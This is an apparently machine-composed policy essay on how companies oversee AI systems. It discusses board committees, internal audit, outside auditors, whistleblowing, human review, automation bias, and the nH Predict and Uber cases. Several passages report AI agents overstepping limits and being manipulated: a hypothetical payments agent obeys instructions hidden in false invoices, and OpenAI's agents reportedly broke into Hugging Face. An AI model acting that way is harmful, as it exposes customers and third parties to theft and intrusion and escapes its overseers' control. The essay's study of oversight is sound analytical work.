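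These counts do not show how accidents or overrides differ between companies with and without a committee. Research on cybersecurity suggests the comparison would be hard to interpret. In 2016, Julia Higgs and colleagues found that companies with a board technology committee were more likely to report a security breach. The link came mainly from new committees and weakened as they became established. A company may set up a committee because it expects attacks, and a committee may find breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. If new AI committees had the same effect, the companies with the best oversight could appear to have the most incidents.

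### Whether directors can know enough

Critics of board oversight argue that directors will always depend on management. Kolter runs a university department, Narasimhan runs a drug company, and neither can spend weeks reading test logs. Executives choose what to test, summarize the results and decide when to call the meeting, often with a launch date already set. So even a committee with the power to halt a release can do little more than ask questions about the material management gives it.

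Other industries have tried to reduce this dependence. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress gave audit committees of listed companies the right to hire their own advisers at the company's expense. The committees must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about the accounts. At large US banks, the chief risk officer must report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI company could copy these arrangements. In the payments example, an adviser who worked for the committee could have read the test log and found the six redirected payments in an afternoon. The engineer could also have reported them to the committee herself.

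Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Lopatto and Field report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. The Foundation's right to use the company's employees gives the committee expertise quickly, but those employees are not independent, because an engineer on loan to the committee still expects to return to a manager who wants the product released.

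These arrangements can also fail. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023. Outside advisers may go easy on a company they hope will hire them again. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) argues that a chief executive may share less with a board that monitors too aggressively, because information that helps directors give better advice also gives them more grounds to interfere. This argument is strongest where the chief executive is the board's only source of information. If the committee's own staff can open the test log without asking, the chief executive gains little by holding back.

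Independent staff also cost money, and a board that counts only the company's losses will hire too few of them, for the same reason that the developer of the payments agent would turn down a $10 million test. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety, so they would not have that reason to hire too few.

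## Internal safety teams, auditors and employees who report problems

Directors who want to check what executives tell them about an AI system need other people to examine the system. These people may be risk specialists or auditors inside the company, outsiders the company lets in, or employees who speak up on their own. Nearly all of them depend on the company, usually for pay or for access to evidence.

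### The three lines model

Many companies use the three lines model to organise their internal checks. It divides risk work among those who run an activity, those who set and check its limits, and internal auditors who report to the board. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began recommending it to banks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett adapted it to companies that develop AI.

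In Schuett's version, the first line consists of the researchers and product managers who build the systems and manage their risks. Responsibility runs up from the head of each project to an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line consists mainly of the risk management, legal and compliance teams, usually under a chief risk officer. They write policies, give expert advice and challenge the first line's work. Schuett counts lawyers as part of the second line only if they support decision-makers and have no power to decide themselves.

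The third line is internal audit, a permanent team that is separate from management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that estimate.

Suppose the developer of the payments agent has fixed the fault its engineer found and added a safeguard. The agent must wait for a person to confirm any payment to an account the customer has never paid before. Customers complain about the delays, and three months after the launch, a product engineer exempts payments below $500. Thieves soon learn to send false invoices for $490. The product manager could restore the full safeguard in minutes or suspend the agent, but she sees only that complaints have fallen.

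The risk team gets a weekly count of held payments from the product team. The count drops by 40%, and the product team explains that customers are mostly paying suppliers they already know. A risk analyst who doubts this can ask for the payment records and take the matter to the chief risk officer, who can take it to the chief executive or the board. But the model does not give the risk team a veto. The company would have to add one, for example by requiring the chief risk officer's signature before anyone weakens a safeguard.

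The internal auditors ignore the weekly count and draw 200 first-time payments at random from the bank records. They find that the agent sent 70 of them without confirmation. They cannot switch the agent off either, but they report the result to the audit committee, and the board can order the chief executive to restore the safeguard. So in the standard model, only the managers who run the agent, their superiors and the board can stop it. The risk team and the auditors make it harder for those people to say they did not know about the problem.

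Audits may also come too late. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three new models could appear between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives weaker assurance. Continuous auditing is faster. A program could compare every first-time payment with the rule and alert the auditors the same day, but it is expensive to set up and somebody has to check it.

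An auditor could examine the agent's behaviour, the safeguards around it or how people decide to change them. Gomez and colleagues call these model-level, system-level and governance-level audits. Tests of how often the agent obeys a false invoice would miss the $500 exemption, because it is in the payment system. An auditor checking the approval procedure might find the right signatures and miss the thefts. Before its huge data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies on paper, but staff had left a known software flaw unrepaired.

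There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces harm. In a 2015 global survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it makes organisations safer. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany compared business units of the same company, and managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But perceived risk is a weak measure, since an audit may reassure people without reducing risk. Critics also argue that several layers of checking let each group assume that another will catch the problem.

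### What makes a check independent

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026) proposes conditions for independent oversight of AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post on Meta's platforms. They want a body whose funding the AI company cannot take back. Its members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The body would control its own membership, draw its members from around the world, and have a defined remit and a duty to act. It would judge the company by standards the company cannot change for convenience, and publish reasoned decisions. Some decisions would bind the company, and it would have to respond publicly to all of them.

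Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Oversight Board and recommend a version of it. They write that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. The binding decisions required Meta to leave up or take down content, which usually costs the company very little. Delaying the payments agent by a month would cost its developer $65 million, so the Board's record provides little evidence about whether a similar body could hold back an AI model.

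Their minimum conditions also leave out access to evidence. Judging a post only requires reading it, but judging an AI model requires test results, logs and often the model itself, all of which the company holds. The risk team in the payments example had a separate budget and honest staff, yet it missed the exemption because it saw only the numbers the product team sent.

Independence therefore has several parts, and a check can fail if any of them is missing. If the product division pays for the risk team, the division's head can cut the team's staff after an awkward report. The board can prevent this by setting the team's budget. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of internal audit, the auditor has a reason to soften bad news, so many companies require the audit committee to approve the dismissal. Auditors also need to be able to open the payment records without asking the people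 they are checking, and to report to the directors without a manager editing the report first.

Auditors are harder to keep independent if they can also stop a system. If they had to approve each release, they would later be auditing their own decisions. It makes more sense to give the power to halt a system to the risk team or a board committee, and let the auditors check whether that group used it when it should have. Gomez and colleagues raise a similar problem with engineers who move into internal audit, and suggest a waiting period before they review controls they helped to design.

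Schuett warns that, whatever the formal rules, senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, who work in the same building and may want a job in management later. Outside reviewers are less exposed to this pressure, but the company may not trust them with its most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a permanent head of internal audit brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The specialists make it harder to suppress a finding, and internal staff can still handle the most sensitive material.

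### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI had a Preparedness team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

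An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. When Constantin added OpenAI's reply on 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. Specialists who work closely with the engineers may notice problems earlier. But some dangers span several fields, such as an agent using hacking skills to obtain biological data, so someone has to assess the risks together. Constantin argued that no single team still did this. According to OpenAI, Jain could, which would fit Schuett's advice to make a single executive responsible for risk management.

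Neither account shows whether the specialists became more dependent on the people they check. Answering that would require knowing who sets their pay, whether they can open test records without permission, and whether Jain can stop a release. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in the following weeks, so it could still stop work after the reorganisation. But the reorganisation may have affected how soon the company noticed problems.

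### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and audits. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers, which correspond roughly to the three lines model with an outside auditor added:

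| Layer of the Accord | Closest part of the three lines model | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models during training and use | First line | How strict the controls must be |
| A team that checks whether the controls work | Second line or internal audit | How far the team is independent of product managers |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance | Qualifications, conflicts of interest, methods and publication |
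| An independent committee of the board | The board | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

The Accord calls for one internal checking team, while Schuett's model has two. Under the Accord, a company could therefore ask the same people to help design a safeguard and later confirm that it works. The outside auditor might notice this problem, but only if the contract lets the auditor examine how the team was set up.

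Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the Accord imposes no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The Accord also does not require companies to publish audit results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. Business Standard adds that the Accord does not provide for a common auditor appointed by the government.

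Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but she is right. The developer of the payments agent, for example, could hire an auditor to test its safeguard on payments above $500. The safeguard would pass every test, and the developer could announce that an independent auditor had approved it.

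An earlier White House agreement had a similar gap. In 2023, the reporters O'Brien and Miller noted that AI companies had promised President Biden some outside oversight without saying who would audit them or hold them to account. The signatories of the 2026 Accord have agreed to meet regularly and set standards, which could supply the missing definitions. But *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that joint standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

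The companies have since agreed to some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that each company would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The White House did not announce that any company had completed a step. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees before they signed, so a committee meeting alone would be a small change. A published contract with an auditor, including what the auditor may inspect, would be much better evidence of change.

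### How fees and access can bias outside auditors

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year in profit from the payments developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report carries a 40% chance of losing the contract, its expected cost to the firm is $2 million. A lenient report hurts the firm only if the agent later fails and people blame the auditor. If the chance of that is 2% and the damage to the firm would be $30 million, the expected cost is $600,000. The firm can therefore expect to be $1.4 million better off if it is lenient. Nobody has to offer a bribe, and the auditors may believe they are giving a good client the benefit of the doubt.

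Depending on a company for access can have the same effect on an auditor as being paid by it. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still needs their permission to do its work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, a METR employee, who told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them.

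His testimony is credible partly because it is unflattering to METR. But he described a pressure and did not identify a report that METR had softened. A company can also influence an evaluation by limiting what the evaluators see. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the most sensitive evidence. Such a review can find faults in the reasoning but may miss a false answer.

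Auditors in other industries have had the same difficulty. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) notes that safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the companies they inspect and often struggle to get the evidence they need. Audits can also turn into box-ticking, which may be worse than no audit if it makes managers feel safe. Mökander draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called financial audits "rituals of verification" because they mainly provide comfort.

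### Embedded evaluators and auditors assigned by the state

Some evaluators could work inside the company for months, with their own accounts on its systems. They could watch tests as they happen, talk informally with engineers, and notice when a safeguard changes between formal reviews. An embedded evaluator at the payments developer might have heard about the $500 exemption on the day an engineer made it, while an auditor who visits once a year would have to find it among thousands of other changes.

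Close contact can also make evaluators sympathetic to the company. US bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report concluded that they had been too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to press their concerns. These examiners were public employees with legal powers. Evaluators working inside an AI company at its invitation would be in a weaker position, because the company could end the arrangement.

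A panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California license AI auditors and withdraw the licence of any who lack independence or skill. The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. If they did, a company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract, which would remove the $2 million cost of a critical report in the earlier example.

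The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

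The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than deciding whether an AI agent is safe, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement cheaply. Few people have the skills to evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies that build those models. A state that assigned auditors at random from this small group would still have conflicts of interest to manage.

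Embedding evaluators in a company affects what they can see, and having the state assign them affects who can replace them. A state could do both by choosing the evaluators, requiring companies to admit them, and moving them to a different company every year or two. Rotation would reduce the risk of divided loyalty, but each new evaluator would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Confidential reports and protection from retaliation

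Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. The engineer who made the $500 exemption and the colleagues who saw the change all know about it. If the product manager dismisses an objection from one of them, a confidential channel would let that employee take it to someone who does not depend on the product's success.

Schuett proposes that employees report problems to internal audit, because it is separate from management and can go directly to the board. Sensitive details, such as how to get round a safeguard, would also stay inside the company. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider an ethics board as another possible contact. They caution that this would work only if employees knew about the channel and trusted it, and if at least one of the ethics board's members had experience with such cases. Badly handled reports could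 leave the employee worse off.

Internal reporting channels seem to help companies that use them. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that US companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Many reports may therefore be a sign of trust rather than misconduct. The finding is a correlation, however, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons.

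Going outside the company is riskier for the employee. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of the large corporate frauds they examined in the United States. In about four-fifths of the cases where the employee was named, that person said they had been dismissed, pushed out or given different duties. Even if the company had other reasons in some of these cases, colleagues who saw what happened would have concluded that reporting was risky.

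Since January 2026, California has barred developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating when staff who assess or manage critical safety risks report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer those staff an anonymous reporting channel and regularly update them on their reports. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the state defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. The payments engineer might qualify for protection, since a serious failure of the agent could cost $5 billion, but she would have to judge this before she reported the problem. The analyst at the freight company would not qualify, because her employer only uses AI and the harm is much smaller.

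Newsom's panel wants to extend the protection to contractors and former employees. Companies often use contractors to test models and can easily decline to renew their contracts. Former employees know about past decisions and no longer fear dismissal, but they may have signed agreements that stop them from talking.

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. For many, the shares were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign. Within days of the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. Publicity clearly changed the contracts, but it is harder to know whether the change led to more reports of safety problems,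 since nobody can count the people who had kept quiet.

### Resignations and collective pressure

AI researchers have considerable power when they threaten to leave together. OpenAI's employees used this power in November 2023 to bring back their chief executive, not to stop an AI system.

One person's resignation mostly serves to alert others. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI set up a board safety committee later that month. The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, though the company had also begun training a new model and may have planned the committee anyway. Resignations can also harm safety, because the most worried people leave and their successors may be less inclined to object.

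Members of advisory bodies can resign together. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the 11 members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project at about the same time, amid widespread public criticism. But the resignations ended the board in its existing form, and its replacement advises on a limited number of products.

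The clearest case of AI employees changing a company's decision is at Google. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But the employees had gained no lasting power to enforce that commitment, and Google removed it in 2025.

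Letters about safety in general are harder to assess, because they do not ask for one specific decision. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms and set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts. California's law now requires part of this, but legislators also had other reasons to act. Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI slowed some of its work in the following weeks, but the break-in alone could explain that.

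## Human review and override in everyday use

Control over an AI system depends far more often on an employee who has a minute or two to accept or reject one of its outputs than on employees who resign or sign open letters, usually to try to change a company's largest decisions about AI. Managers largely determine whether a reviewer can overrule the system, because they decide how many reviewers to hire, how long each may spend on a case, what evidence they see, and what happens to those who disagree with it.

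### Before, during and after an action

The payments agent's original safeguard held each first payment to a new account until a person confirmed it. Requiring approval before the action can prevent the harm entirely, but it takes a person's time in every case and delays good payments along with bad ones.

With monitoring, the agent makes payments without asking for approval, while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. One person can watch many payments this way, but has to notice a problem and react before the money has gone. The company also needs a fast way to stop the agent. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took hours to stop a run that monitoring software had flagged.

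Someone who reviews payments after the agent has made them has time to do it properly and may find a pattern that isn't visible in any single payment, but cannot recover money that a thief has withdrawn. It therefore makes sense to require approval beforehand only for actions that are hard to undo, such as a first payment to a new account, and to check a sample of the routine ones later.

### How long a reviewer has

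Suppose a wholesaler uses the payments agent, and one clerk has to confirm 400 held payments in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. A proper review means opening the invoice, comparing the account number with the supplier's earlier ones and sometimes phoning the supplier. If that takes five minutes on average, she can review 96 payments a day, and the wholesaler would need just over four clerks to review all 400.

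If the wholesaler has only one clerk, either 304 of the 400 payments get no real check or all 400 get a glance. Its records would look the same in both cases, because they show only that a person approved every payment.

The wholesaler could use the same clerk's time better by sorting the payments first. If she spent 20 seconds on each of the 300 that look safest, she would have 380 minutes left for the other 100, or nearly four minutes each. But if the agent does the sorting, a false invoice that it fails to detect may also end up in the safe pile.

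Besides enough time, the clerk needs training in how the agent fails, such as by following instructions hidden in an invoice, which it sometimes does. She also needs to see the invoice itself. If her screen shows only the agent's summary, "routine payment to existing supplier", she has no independent evidence to check it against.

Disagreeing with the agent may also take her more time and cause her more trouble than agreeing. Suppose she can approve a payment with one click but must spend ten minutes on a report to reject one. Each rejection then takes up the time she has for more than eight other payments. If she rejects a genuine payment, an angry supplier rings her manager the same afternoon. If she approves a false one, the loss may go unnoticed for weeks, and she can say that the agent recommended it. She therefore has good reasons to agree with the agent, though nobody has told her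 to. Her manager may have little reason to change this if his bonus depends on AI adoption.

### What an override rate can show

Companies can easily count how often reviewers overrule a system, but the number is hard to interpret. If reviewers never reject a correct output by mistake, then

override rate = e × d

where e is the share of outputs that are wrong and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the clerk rejects two of her 400 payments, a rate of 0.5%. The agent may have made two errors, both of which she caught. Or it may have made 20, of which she caught one in ten and let 18 through. The override rate is identical.

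Checking a random sample of the payments she approved would distinguish these cases. Another person would spend the full five minutes on each payment, without knowing her decision. If she catches every error, the sample will contain none. If she catches one in ten, about 4.5% of her approved payments are wrong, so a sample of 200 should contain about nine errors and has only about a one in 10,000 chance of containing none. Checking 200 payments would take one person just over two working days, so internal auditors could do it every quarter.

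The wholesaler could also plant false invoices among the real ones and count how many she stops. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Planted cases measure d directly, but only for the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Neither method works well for very rare failures, since a sample of 200 will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 payments.

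A higher override rate is not necessarily better. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a job test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The managers may have had good reasons that length of employment does not capture, but the result is a reason not to set reviewers a target for overrides. A company needs to know how often its reviewers' overrides are correct and how often they accept a wrong recommendation.

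### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training alone did not protect them.

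Reviewers seem to accept more AI errors when disagreeing with the system means extra work. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task, and required some of them to correct any error they flagged. Those people accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it, which suggests that a company should be careful about giving review work to its most enthusiastic AI users.

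People can also adopt an AI system's biases. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. When the bias was severe, participants followed it in about 90% of their choices. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates.

Better working conditions may reduce automation bias. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. When the assistant was wrong, participants' accuracy fell about 15 percentage points below that of people working alone. They rejected more of the wrong answers when the researchers paid them for being right and told them their results immediately. The wholesaler's clerk learns about a false invoice weeks later or never, but planted invoices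 could give her feedback the same day.

These experiments used short tasks with invented cases, and a doctor with a real patient may take more care. But real reviewers do the same work for months, usually with a system that is right far more often than the ones tested, and that could make them less alert.

### A software company with too few reviewers

Software engineering offers better field evidence, where companies keep detailed records of who reviewed what. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a "2×" target in June 2025. Engineers were to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main code.

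The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for whatever affected the whole company in a given month, they estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as the developer used it more.

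The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half.

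Reviewers examined more code in total than before, but the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. The number that human reviewers commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to roughly 99.

This does not prove that the code got worse. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though their measures would miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, which suggests that at least some reviewers were checking them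 before approval.

The study covers one company, which was keen on AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so gains elsewhere may well be smaller. Developers chose when to start using AI, and estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The doubled load on reviewers comes from a simple count, so it does not depend on those estimates.

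The company had set a numerical target for merged changes, which gave no credit for careful review. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a human. Late in the study, the company introduced automatic approval for some changes. That may be reasonable for a spelling correction on a web page, but somebody should decide it deliberately, before a backlog of unreviewed work leaves little choice.

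### How people supervise coding agents

AI agents can ask for approval dozens of times in an hour. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. But someone who approves nearly every request is likely to read the next one less carefully.

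Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. In a separate study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions to monitoring them, and may have learned when to step in.

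Both sets of figures come from the company that sells the product. They do not show how many harmful actions users missed, or whether the interruptions came in time. Programmers can usually undo a bad change to code, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people would supervise an agent that sends money.

### The dispute over nH Predict

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health programme for older people. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, helps these plans manage care for patients who have left hospital. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing home by comparing them with earlier patients. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had pressed staff to keep to these estimates.

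According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Staff who missed it risked discipline or dismissal. One told STAT she lost her job for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. STAT's summary of its series, in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target.

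Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, describe a patient whose estimated stay was 16.6 days. One per cent of that is four hours, so a target for each patient would leave case managers almost no room for judgement. A target for the average of a whole caseload would leave more, but a case manager who let one patient stay five days longer than predicted would then have to save about five days on others, whatever their condition.

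UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides who gets care. A naviHealth spokesman said in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* that the software's predictions of length of stay "are estimates only". According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use the software to help decide when to review a patient's stay.

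Parts of both accounts could be true. A physician may make every denial while a target influences which cases reach the physician, and how early. A coordinator who fears dismissal over long stays has a reason to refer a patient as soon as the predicted date arrives. The only real protection is then the physician's review, which depends on how much time and information the physician has. In the case that Ross and Herman describe, a medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while arguing that the patient no longer qualified for coverage. This casts some doubt on UnitedHealth's account, but the patient had a different insurer, and citing an estimate does not prove that it decided the case.

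Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue because UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining claims therefore depend on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and the court may never determine how accurate the software is.

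The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, although it had objected that they were irrelevant. It does not have to disclose the software's source code or data. The court expressly left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

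The case was still far from a verdict in the autumn of 2026. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a new defence. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the request came only weeks before their expert evidence was due. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given them until 14 September to file expert declarations in support of a class action, which would cover other affected members. Under the earlier *Scheduling Order* (2025), work with trial experts was to run until April 2027.

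Many accounts of the lawsuit say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, traces the figure to the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Independent doctors could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of them.

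The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began working with naviHealth in 2019. The timing suggests that nH Predict may have contributed, but the Senate's figures cover requests for approval before care begins, and UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny those requests. A change in the company's general policy could also have raised the rate.

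### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how much the company had come to rely on the employee.

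The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any hard emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

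Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to a single operator, with a tablet to make the recording easier. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped paying attention.

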